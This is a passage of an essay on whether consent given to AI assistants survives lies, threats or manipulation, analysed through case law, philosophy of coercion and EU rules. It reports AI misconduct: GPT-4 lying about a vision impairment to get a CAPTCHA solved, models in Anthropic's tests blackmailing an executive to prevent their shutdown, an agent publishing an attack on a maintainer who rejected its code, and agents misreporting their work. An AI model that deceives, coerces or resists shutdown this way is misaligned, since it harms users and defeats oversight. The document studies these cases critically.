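His test does not match the distinction between factum and inducement. The homeowner knows that she is letting a stranger into her house. The false meter reader lies about who he is and why he has come, which sounds like a lie about her reason for opening the door, but her consent still fails. A mailbox is more like the house than the eye clinic is, because Helen does not want companies reading her letters unless they are doing something for her. A company that poses as a travel assistant to collect material for advertising therefore looks a lot like the false meter reader. A shop's public website is more like the clinic, so an agent that poses as an ordinary customer only to compare prices there is in roughly the critic's position.

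The Fourth Circuit applied Posner's analysis to employees in *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999). Two ABC reporters had used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets, where they secretly filmed. The court found no case suggesting that a lie on a résumé makes a new employee a trespasser when she arrives for work, and held that it does not. But the reporters did trespass by filming in areas closed to the public, against their employer's interests, because this exceeded what Food Lion had permitted. The jury had awarded one dollar for the trespass.

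The judges acknowledged that other courts disagreed with one another. A New York court had held that a reporter who posed as a patient, using a false identity and insurance card, could not rely on the doctor's consent. An Alabama court had held that consent to enter is valid even if the visitor obtained it by fraud.

*Food Lion* suggests that an agent's permission for access can survive a minor lie without covering everything the agent does afterward. If the assistant exaggerates its number of subscribers, it may still have permission to be in Helen's mailbox, but the company would wrong her if it then copied her letters for another client.

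Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2003) whether the rules for houses also apply to email. During a business dispute, Alwyn Farey-Jones and his lawyer subpoenaed the email of a company called ICA from its internet provider, NetGate, which handed over a sample. According to The Register's *Hacking by subpoena ruled illegal* (2003), a magistrate called the subpoena "massively overbroad" and "patently unlawful", and ordered Farey-Jones to pay more than $9,000. People at ICA whose messages he had obtained then sued. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived the claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Stored Communications Act, which protects messages held by a provider.

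Farey-Jones argued that NetGate had authorized the access by not challenging the subpoena. Judge Alex Kozinski rejected this by asking whether the same deceit would defeat consent to a physical entry. Stanford CIS (2004), an internet law centre, explains that the mistake must concern "the essential character of the act itself", meaning whatever makes the act harmful or offensive, rather than a side issue that merely induces consent. NetGate knew it was handing over a customer's email but wrongly believed that a valid subpoena required it to. The court held that this mistake was enough to invalidate its consent, because private snooping is a different invasion from an inspection backed by legal authority. By the same reasoning, Helen's consent would probably fail if an assistant falsely told her that tax law required it to read her bank statements.

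In *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), law professor Orin Kerr used the two kinds of fraud to argue for a narrower computer crime law. He proposed that access should count as unauthorized only when someone gets around a barrier in the software, such as a password, and not when someone merely breaks the terms of use. Breaking the terms resembles fraud in the inducement, because the owner agreed to let the user in, but on a false assumption about how the user would behave. Logging in with a stolen password is closer to fraud in the factum, because the owner agreed to admit one person and someone else got in.

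Under Kerr's proposal, a company commits a computer crime if it tricks Helen into typing her password on a fake page and then logs in as her, but probably not if it lies about advertising and receives an ordinary access token. This seems a sensible limit on a criminal statute, but it leaves open whether the company wrongs Helen by lying about advertising.

### Does any lie that matters invalidate consent?

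Dougherty thinks the traditional rule excuses too many lies. He writes about sex, where many people see lying about one's job or romantic intentions as only a minor wrong, but he bases his argument on general claims about rights over persons and property. He calls a feature a *deal-breaker* if it makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. On his view, deception that conceals a deal-breaker invalidates consent, however trivial the fact seems to anyone else.

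Dougherty gives three arguments for this. One is that separating the core of an act from its periphery means deciding which features are important, and that decision belongs to the person whose consent is at stake. In another, Aisha wants to bring her dog into Dougherty's apartment and knows that he loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him that her Chihuahua is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. She can hardly defend herself by saying that he agreed to admit her dog. If he had said "as long as it isn't a Chihuahua", he would clearly not have consented, and leaving this unsaid makes no difference because she knew his view.

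Dougherty's third and most controversial argument starts from his *Intentions Thesis*, that the rights we waive are the rights we intend to waive. Intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who agrees to admit a dog does not intend to admit a rabid one, even if she never thinks about rabies. Dougherty concludes that a person consents to what happens only if she would still agree to it if she knew all of its features.

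Dougherty accepts an awkward consequence of this. In one example, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty says that Courtney has not validly consented, but Candace is fully excused because she could not be expected to know. He adds that property law might reasonably protect someone like Candace who relied on the arrangement in good faith.

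In *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, Manson (2017) replies that deal-breakers vary in strength. A lie about age may tip the balance for someone who could easily have decided differently, while a lie about religion may deceive someone who would rather die than sleep with someone outside their faith. Manson defends the theory that deception reduces voluntariness by degrees, as threats do, and that only lies about strong deal-breakers invalidate consent.

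He also distinguishes permitting a type of person from permitting one person because of a false belief about him. If a woman puts out clothes under a sign that offers them to the homeless, a man with a home who takes them wrongs her. But suppose she leaves a package labelled for Bob, who looks homeless but is a well-paid professor of logic. Bob has her permission to take it, although she would not have offered it had she known. This is a good objection to the Intentions Thesis, but not to Dougherty's claim about deception, because Bob did not deceive anyone.

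In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) agree with Dougherty that a lie about any deal-breaker can invalidate consent, but reject his explanation. If undiscovered deal-breakers invalidate consent, two people on a first date would have to spend at least an hour searching for them before having sex, because near-strangers are quite likely to have one. People who merely regretted a decision could also turn out never to have consented. A person could even make an earlier consent valid by ceasing to mind the thing that had invalidated it.

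Bromwich and Millum rely instead on control, which they also used to explain why a researcher may not hide a known risk. In their example, Yadira asks Dashawn for fifty dollars for refugee children and plans to keep the money. She knows that he would refuse if he knew the truth, so she controls his choice as much as if she had threatened him. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did and did not control her choice, so Courtney's consent is valid. Bromwich and Millum also reject Manson's scale, because a lie that only just changes the victim's decision still gives the liar control, and it is no comfort to the victim that she might easily have had different preferences.

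In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) hold instead that a deceived person often gives valid consent, but to an act other than the one that took place, and that conventions of meaning help determine which lies have this effect. In software, for example, "read-only" has a settled meaning, and sending mail clearly falls outside it. In *Consent and deception*, Jubb (2017) argues that some deceptions are more serious than others, both in sex and elsewhere.

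Bromwich and Millum's control account seems the most workable for grants to companies. A provider with a million subscribers will do something that some of them would object to if they knew, such as hosting its servers in a country they dislike. Dougherty would have to say that the provider is blamelessly trespassing in their mailboxes. Under the control account, the provider must not lie about facts that it has reason to think will decide someone's answer, which any honest company can do.

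### Four lies to Helen

The tests are easier to compare on small changes to Helen's case. Suppose that she would have refused access had she known the truth, and that the company deliberately told her one of these lies:

- *The act.* The screen says that the connection only lets the assistant read her mail. It also lets the assistant send mail, which it does.
- *The purpose.* The assistant says that it needs her mail to plan the trip. The company already has everything it needs for that, and wants her letters for advertising.
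- *The requester.* Another company copies the name and logo of Helen's assistant. It plans her trip perfectly well.
- *A trivial fact.* The assistant says that its developers work in the town where Helen grew up. They work somewhere else.

| Test | The act | The purpose | The requester | A trivial fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional rule on fraud | Invalid | Invalid if she permitted reading only for the trip; otherwise valid | Probably invalid, as with the false husband | Valid |
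| Contract rule | Void if she had no reasonable chance to learn the truth; otherwise voidable | Voidable | At least voidable | Voidable only if she was justified in relying on it |
| Posner's protected interest | Invalid | Probably invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Dougherty | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| The theory Manson defends | She did not permit sending | Depends on what she permitted and how strongly she objects | She permitted a different company | Valid unless the town matters enormously to her |
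| Bromwich and Millum | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid only if the company had reason to think it would decide her answer |

All of the tests protect Helen from the lie about sending mail, but they may differ on how much of her grant remains valid. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, as the Fourth Circuit quotes it, makes consent ineffective "for the unexpected invasion or harm", so a court could hold that the assistant had permission to read her mail but not to send any. For Dougherty, and for Bromwich and Millum, the whole grant is invalid because she would not have connected the mailbox at all if she had known the truth.

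Manson explains the impostor's case with an example. A woman tells a man she believes is her canoeing partner that he may borrow her canoe. If he is impersonating her partner, he has no permission, because her consent was for her partner. The impostor company likewise has no permission, even though it planned the trip well.

The lie about purpose causes the most trouble, and it is probably the one companies have most reason to tell. The strongest reason to call Helen's consent invalid is that people ordinarily give others access to private letters for a particular purpose. A company that knows this should not be able to rely on having asked for general "access to your mail".

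The answer for the lie about the town should depend on whether the company had any sign that the town mattered to Helen. A company that puts a false address in its advertising has behaved badly, but it has hardly taken control of her decision. But if Helen asked where the developers worked and said she would only deal with local firms, the assistant's lie would be no different from Yadira's.

### False statements that nobody intended

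A language model can also put a false statement in a request for permission by itself. Suppose the assistant tells Helen that it cannot send mail from her account, although it can, and nobody at the company wrote that statement or knows about it.

Helen would probably have difficulty suing for fraud. According to the Fourth Circuit, a plaintiff in North Carolina must show that the defendant made a false statement about a material fact, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and intended her to rely on it. She must also show that reasonably relying on it injured her. Food Lion could not show this injury, although nobody disputed that the reporters had lied. It had paid their wages because they did the work, so the court threw out the fraud verdict and the $315,000 in punitive damages. Helen's case also lacks intent, unless the software itself can have intent.

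*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines intention and belief by how a system behaves, so its definition of deception does not depend on whether the system has a mind. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, so that it might as well have done something else if the outcome had been guaranteed. It believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true and would act differently if it observed that the statement was false. One system deceives another if it intentionally influences the other's decision and the other believes something false that the deceiver does not believe.

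The company could test its assistant by checking when it claims to be unable to send mail and whether it ever tries to send any. The assistant is deceiving people if it makes the claim only when a user is hesitating but sends mail whenever a task calls for it. If it makes the claim to everyone and never tries to send anything, it is mistaken about its abilities rather than deceptive. Helen can't run this test because she sees only her own conversation.

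In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest instead that the law should either ascribe intentions to AI programs, as when it presumes that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, or hold the programs to objective standards of reasonable behaviour. The responsibility then falls on the people and companies that design and use them. A company that uses software in place of a human employee should not owe a lighter duty of care as a result. If a salesperson had told Helen that the connection could not send mail, the company could not rely on her answer just because head office did not know about the conversation.

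In contract law, the rule on innocent misrepresentation already lets Helen cancel over a false statement about a material fact, whether or not anyone meant to deceive her. The falsehood may also come from someone other than the company, such as a criminal whose email hijacks the assistant and makes it display a misleading request. Section 164 generally lets the victim cancel in such cases too, unless the other party, in good faith and with no reason to know of the deception, has given something of value or materially relied on the agreement.

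Dougherty would say that Helen's consent is invalid, although the company may have an excuse. Bromwich and Millum's account depends on what the recipient "knows and ought to disclose", so it also seems to make her consent invalid. They treat Candace's ignorance as harmless because she was no better informed than Courtney, but Helen's company is better informed than Helen. It knows what the connection can do, and is unaware only that its own software gave her different information. In a footnote to the amended *Theofel* opinion, Kozinski cites a leading treatise for a similar idea, that consent is probably invalid if the defendant "ought to have known" of the other person's mistake.

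Intent should therefore matter a good deal to blame and damages, but much less to whether the grant is valid. If the permission depended on a false statement about something material, the company should not be able to rely on that permission.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story of an AI deceiving someone to get help comes from OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether the model could gather resources and evade control. In one exercise, the model needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a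 vision impairment, and he supplied the answer.

GPT-4 came up with the lie about eyesight itself, but a researcher had pointed it towards TaskRabbit and carried out its actions, since it could not browse the web by itself. The common retelling, in which a machine tricked a human on its own initiative, is therefore misleading. We can learn little from the episode about what GPT-4 would have done without help, and even less about today's far more capable agents.

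The worker gave his labour rather than access to an account, but the same tests for deception apply. He knew he was solving a CAPTCHA for somebody, but was wrong about who wanted it solved and why. Under the traditional rule, this is fraud in the inducement, and his consent stands. Under the control account, his question matters a great deal because it gave the other side reason to think the answer might change his mind. If he would have refused to help a robot, his consent was invalid. The model's written reasoning also fits the definition of deception that Ward and colleagues published later that year, since the model lied to get the puzzle solved and did not act as though the lie were true. Whether or not the worker's consent was valid, he had no power to waive the website's objection to software.

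### What agents tell the people who authorize them

Most false statements by agents are much duller than this. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analyzed 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted these into 23 categories. A language model did most of the sorting, and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Of these, 1,148, or 17.3 percent, were misrepresentations:

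| What the agent misrepresented | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| What it had done | 679 | 10.3% |
| The state of the files or systems it was working on | 213 | 3.2% |
| Its own tools and abilities | 204 | 3.1% |
| What a source said | 52 | 0.8% |

These figures are shares of complaints and do not measure how often agents mislead people. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures those users had met most often were not the ones most common on Reddit. Checked against human judgments, the sorting model was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

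An agent's false report about finished work cannot invalidate permission the user gave beforehand, but it can affect the next grant. In one post, an agent reported updating 15 files when it had left one unchanged. A user who believed that report might let the agent do its next job unsupervised. A false statement about files or systems can affect the permission the user is giving at the time. Someone who approves a deletion because the agent wrongly says there is a backup is mistaken about how much harm to expect, and in tort law that kind of mistake can defeat consent.

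Misstatements about tools come closest to fraud in the factum. One user reported that an agent with a connection to Gmail had said it could not email anyone. A person who grants access on that basis is wrong about what she is handing over. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that agents have also asked permission for actions they had already taken, so the person who answered wrongly believed there was still something to decide.

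In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, users thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. This is a weakness of treating a deceived person's grant as merely voidable. Helen can cancel only after she discovers the lie, and she may never discover it if the assistant is her main source of information about what it does in her mailbox.

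## When do threats, pressure or persuasion make a grant invalid?

A person who knows all the facts can still fail to give valid consent. Suppose the assistant tells Helen that it will send her sister's letter about the divorce to the whole family unless she raises its spending limit to 2,000 dollars. She believes it and raises the limit. Nobody has deceived her, but the company can hardly claim that she permitted the extra spending. Cases are harder to judge when refusing would merely leave her somewhat worse off, or when the assistant argues so well that she no longer wants to refuse.

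### Threats and offers

Most recent philosophical work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his account, one person coerces another not to do something when he credibly claims that he will make doing it less attractive, and the other refrains partly to avoid that consequence. In Helen's case, the action she is pressured not to take would be refusing permission.

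These conditions would also cover much ordinary trade. A travel agent who books holidays only for customers who pay attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. Philosophers therefore compare what happens to someone who refuses a proposal with a *baseline*, roughly how things would normally have gone without it. The proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. A robber is making a threat because, without his demand, his victim would normally have kept her purse and not been hurt. The travel agent is making an offer, since a customer who refuses goes without a holiday she would not normally have had anyway.

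What counts as normal is not always obvious. Nozick imagined an owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does what the owner wants. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick judged such proposals against whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes this one a threat.

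Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives a two-part moral test for coercion. The proposer must indicate that he will make the other person worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, which often means violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that different baselines for judging "worse off" can suit different questions.

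Helen's case passes the first part easily. The assistant has the letter only because she let it into her mailbox to plan a trip, so sending the letter to anyone else would itself wrong her. Ordinary blackmail is more puzzling, because a blackmailer often threatens something he has a right to do, such as telling the truth about an affair. Helen also seems to have no reasonable choice, if exposure would badly hurt her sister.

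### Duress and police searches

Contract law uses a similar test. Under section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a person can cancel an agreement if the other party's improper threat led her to make it and left her no reasonable alternative. Threats to commit crimes are improper, and so are some threats to do lawful things, such as having someone prosecuted. The agreement is normally voidable, and is void only if someone physically compels her, for example by forcing her hand to sign.

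*Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), decided by New York's highest court, shows that whether a threat invalidates an agreement can depend on the threatened party's alternatives. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy when its supplier Austin stopped delivering parts and demanded higher prices and a second order. Loral asked the ten other manufacturers on its approved list, but none could deliver in time, and it faced damages if it was late. The court held that Loral had agreed to Austin's demands under duress. Loral would probably have lost if another manufacturer could have delivered on time, even though Austin's threat would have been just as improper.

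American law on police searches also deals with less overt pressure. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), four officers came to the home of Hattie Leath, a 66-year-old widow whose grandson was a suspect. After one told her he had a search warrant, she let them in, and they found a rifle. At trial, the prosecution relied on her permission instead of the warrant. The Supreme Court held that she had not validly consented, because an officer who claims to have a warrant in effect tells the occupant she has no right to resist.

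*Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973) was less protective. A California officer stopped a car with a burned-out headlight and asked a passenger, whose brother owned the car, for permission to search it. The passenger said "Sure, go ahead", and the police found stolen cheques. The Court held that prosecutors must prove consent was voluntary under all the circumstances, but need not prove that the person knew he could refuse. The majority thought it impractical for officers to give detailed warnings in informal encounters. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that a person who does not know he can refuse has not really made a choice.

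Marshall's objection seems stronger for software, because a company writes its permission screen once and could tell every user about the right to refuse with almost no extra effort. *Bumper* also suggests that pressing "Continue" may not count as consent when the screen falsely announces "Full access is required" and offers no other button, because the user may have concluded that the decision was not hers.

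### Agents that make threats

In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether AI models would make threats themselves. It placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could read company email and send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model discovered that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one run, Claude Opus 4 told him that his wife, his superiors and the board would hear about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

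Anthropic ran a text version 100 times with each model. The model had instructions to promote American interests, and the company in the scenario planned to replace it with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and GPT-4o in 15 percent. If a real Kyle had given in, his permission for the system to keep running would have been invalid under every test above.

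The researchers had deliberately closed off other options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board was unreachable. The models generally preferred ethical methods when those were available. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a later experiment by Gomez, in which giving models an independent channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent across ten models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used sensitive information as leverage even when nothing threatened their goals or autonomy.

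Newer models from Anthropic do much better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this evaluation. Haiku 4.5's own score is weaker evidence than it appears. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), explains that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and that such training can suppress blackmail in the test without much improving behaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 reached a near-zero blackmail rate this way but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Later models' scores are better evidence, though only about Claude.

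In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project requires a human who understands any new code (quoted in Daring Fireball, *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026). The agent then published an angry attack on him. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

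Publishing the attack was not quite a threat in Nozick's sense, because the agent harmed its target without first proposing a bargain. But people also give in after being punished, because they fear more punishment. If a maintainer accepted code only to stop further attacks, his approval would be no freer than if the agent had threatened him in advance.

As with lies, the Restatement generally lets the victim of a threat cancel an agreement even if the threat came from someone outside it, with an exception for innocent parties who have relied on the agreement. A company whose own assistant made the threat has a poor claim to that exception, even if it never told the assistant to threaten anyone. Philosophers have recently begun to discuss consent that one party coerces and another relies on, and one of the main issues is what the relying party knew or should have known. If a criminal had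 hijacked the assistant, the company might be excused for the first payment, but it could not keep using the higher limit after learning that Helen had approved it because of a threat.

### Services that require full access

Suppose instead that the company refuses to plan trips for anyone who won't connect an entire mailbox. This is an offer under Wertheimer's test, because Helen has no right to the service and can still book the trip herself if she refuses. For the same reason, the law of duress would not help her.

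The answer may change if Helen already uses the service. Nozick also described a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money, but one day will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The addict has no moral claim to the drugs, but Nozick still counted this as a threat, because the addict would prefer the usual arrangement as the baseline. Suppose that Helen's assistant has worked from forwarded messages for a year, and the company now says it will stop unless she connects her mailbox. This is a threat on Nozick's approach, but on Wertheimer's it depends on what she is owed. If she has already paid for another year on the old terms, the company is threatening to withhold something that belongs to her. If she pays monthly, it can probably change its terms. Wertheimer's answer seems better, because on Nozick's a company could hardly ever drop a feature without threatening its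 customers.

Some philosophers think that offers can be coercive too. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats to leave. A company would be doing something similar if it stopped customers from moving their bookings to a rival and then demanded more access. Joan McGregor argues that superior bargaining power can make an offer coercive even if the stronger party did not create that power. On her account, the weaker party must depend on the stronger party, and the stronger party must have influence over whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm and decide to exploit that influence. A travel assistant rarely has such power, but an agent that a hospital requires its patients to use might.

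European data protection law is stricter than any of these tests. It requires consent to be "freely given". Consent is not free, according to the GDPR's recitals, if a person cannot refuse without detriment. Under Article 7(4), authorities must take "utmost account" of whether a service requires consent to data processing it does not need. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board gave the example of a photo-editing app that works only if users turn on location tracking. The users' consent is not freely given, because photo editing does not require their location.

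In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's highest court held that users must be able to refuse unnecessary data processing without giving up the whole service. The company may offer them an equivalent version without that processing, for an appropriate fee if necessary. The court also held that a company's dominant position does not automatically invalidate consent, but is an important factor in deciding whether users chose freely.

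Helen's company would probably fail this test if it insisted on ten years of mail when a few messages were enough. It may not need GDPR consent for those few messages, because the regulation separately allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract, so the requirement matters most for the rest of the mail. An assistant makes this line harder to draw, because almost any old message could slightly improve its suggestions. But a message that might be useful is not necessary for booking a hotel, and the rule would protect very little if it treated every useful message as necessary.

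### "I can't finish without more access"

An assistant can also put pressure on its user by reporting a problem. Halfway through planning the trip, Helen's assistant tells her that it can't book the hotel without access to her bank account. If the hotel accepts only bank transfers, this is a warning, because the assistant is describing a consequence it does not control. A threat, in Nozick's sense, is a claim that the speaker will bring the consequence about. An accurate warning is part of good disclosure, and Helen's consent can be valid even if she dislikes both options, but a false report is deception.

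If the company designed the assistant to stop at that point, the company does control the consequence, and Helen's entitlements matter again. The timing matters too. Suppose the assistant has already bought a non-refundable train ticket, and the company knew from the start that the assistant would need the bank account. By waiting to ask, the company has made refusal more expensive, much as Austin did by withholding parts when Loral had a deadline. Helen probably still has a reasonable alternative, because she can book a room herself in ten minutes. A traveller stranded at a foreign airport at midnight may not have one if the assistant holds all her reservations. The company can avoid most of this pressure by having the assistant ask for everything it expects to need before it spends any money.

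Helen may not be able to tell an unavoidable problem from a design choice. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent's confident account of events can encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. The assistant should therefore tell her why the booking failed and how she could complete it without giving more access.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them, so it does not undermine her consent. Manipulation might undermine it, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several accounts and difficult cases for each.

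One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Few real tactics work without the target thinking at all, so some philosophers require only that the influence be hidden. But guilt trips and nagging can be manipulative, and they are usually obvious to the target. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include dressing well for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

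According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential view treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that he considers faulty. Iago does this to Othello, and an assistant would do it by making Helen panic that a hotel is filling up when it has plenty of rooms. This view has difficulty explaining peer pressure and nagging, which can succeed without tricking anyone.

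Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both kinds of case by saying that a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness that will make them unable to resist. Critics object that this either-or definition doesn't explain what the two have in common. Using someone's weakness is also not always wrong. A friend who knows that Helen puts things off might phone her every evening until she books her train, and she might be grateful.

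Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits software particularly well. He thinks a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. Suppose Helen's company tries hundreds of wordings for its permission screen and keeps whichever gets the most approvals. The staff may hide nothing and may not believe that the winning wording gives bad reasons, but they have not asked whether it helps people decide. On Klenk's view this can be manipulation, though it probably would not count as manipulation on a trickery account that depends on what the manipulator believes.

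The company has to choose some wording and put one button first, but that doesn't justify choosing the order that makes people least likely to refuse. Defenders of *nudges*, small changes to how people see their options, argue that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. For example, a surgeon must describe an operation as having either a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent death rate, and patients may respond differently to each. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

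Not every manipulative tactic invalidates a grant. If Helen would have agreed anyway, a bright green Allow button doesn't make her permission invalid. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. He would find it awkward to resist her, but not overwhelmingly difficult. It seems reasonable to apply the control account's approach to lies and ask whether the tactic changed the person's answer and whether the requester had reason to know that it would. If the assistant tells Helen that it would feel hurt if she kept her calendar private, and she agrees only to spare its feelings, the company should not rely on her permission, even if sharing the calendar does her no harm. Contract law also recognizes undue influence, which is unfair persuasion by someone who dominates another person or holds a position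 of trust.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or others.

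Authorities need not prove that a company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. It is less clear when a technique that a model picked up in training counts as "purposefully" manipulative. The ban's biggest limit is that it requires significant harm. An assistant that guilt-trips Helen into sharing her calendar probably falls outside the ban, while one that frightens people into handing over their savings could easily fall within it. The article regulates the sale and use of AI systems and does not decide whether a particular person's consent is valid, so a grant can be invalid even if the system that obtained it is legal.

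### How persuasive are AI systems?

Several large experiments have compared how well AI systems and people persuade others. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online. When given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and education, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that were not ties.

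*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against people who could earn bonuses for persuading others. The 1,242 participants included quiz takers who chatted with a persuader before answering. When arguing for the correct answer, the model raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and the humans raised it by 7.8. When arguing for a wrong answer, the model lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and the humans lowered it by 7.8.

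The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) by Hackenburg and colleagues, involved 76,977 people in Britain and 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. The same changes tended to make its claims less accurate.

These experiments measured changes in opinions and quiz answers, not whether people would grant access to an account. The persuader was also a stranger with little or no personal information about them. Helen's assistant has read her mail and helped her for months, and today's models are much more capable than those tested. Her assistant could well be more persuasive, but the experiments do not measure by how much.

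Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied requests for approval directly in *Inter-Agent Influence*, although the approver was also an AI. In three settings, one agent asked another to approve something that the rules gave the second agent grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. In another setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told the requesting agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the other. Without such instructions, the requesting agent got its preferred meeting time in 2.7 percent of runs.

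| Instruction to the requesting agent | Increase in approvals | Got the meeting time it wanted | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Approvals may have increased partly because these agents could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. Some models also refused to coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95 percent of its coercion runs in the approval settings. Approvers that rejected a request after a threat named the coercion 80 percent of the time and usually added that the threat did not affect their assessment.

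People may react to threats and lies quite differently, so these results are evidence about how requesters behave, not about how Helen would respond. The most worrying result for her is that when agents were told to persuade, 57 percent of their conversations in the approval settings contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 percent without that instruction. This happened even though their instructions forbade them to make things up. A company that tells its assistant to encourage users to connect their mailboxes may therefore get many false claims, even if it also tells the assistant to be honest.

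### Does persuasive skill invalidate consent by itself?

Some people will conclude that nobody can validly consent to a request from a sufficiently persuasive AI. One argument for this starts from the control account, which holds that a lie invalidates consent because it lets the liar control the decision. An assistant that can persuade almost anyone to agree seems to have the same control without lying.

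Good advisers also get a yes from almost everyone, which is a problem for this argument. When a doctor explains to patients with pneumonia why they need antibiotics, nearly all of them agree, as she could have predicted. Their consent is valid because they are responding to good reasons that she has described truthfully. It would be strange if explaining the treatment more clearly made their consent invalid.

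The ability to mislead people wrongs nobody until someone uses it, so it does not by itself invalidate consent. A better version of the argument that it does is that a very skilled persuader could have obtained the yes whether or not the request was a good one. The quiz experiment gives this some support, since the model that was better than people at leading others to right answers was also better at leading them to wrong ones. But a trusted surgeon could also talk patients into operations they don't need, and their consent to the operations they do need is still valid. The ability to mislead does make safeguards more important.

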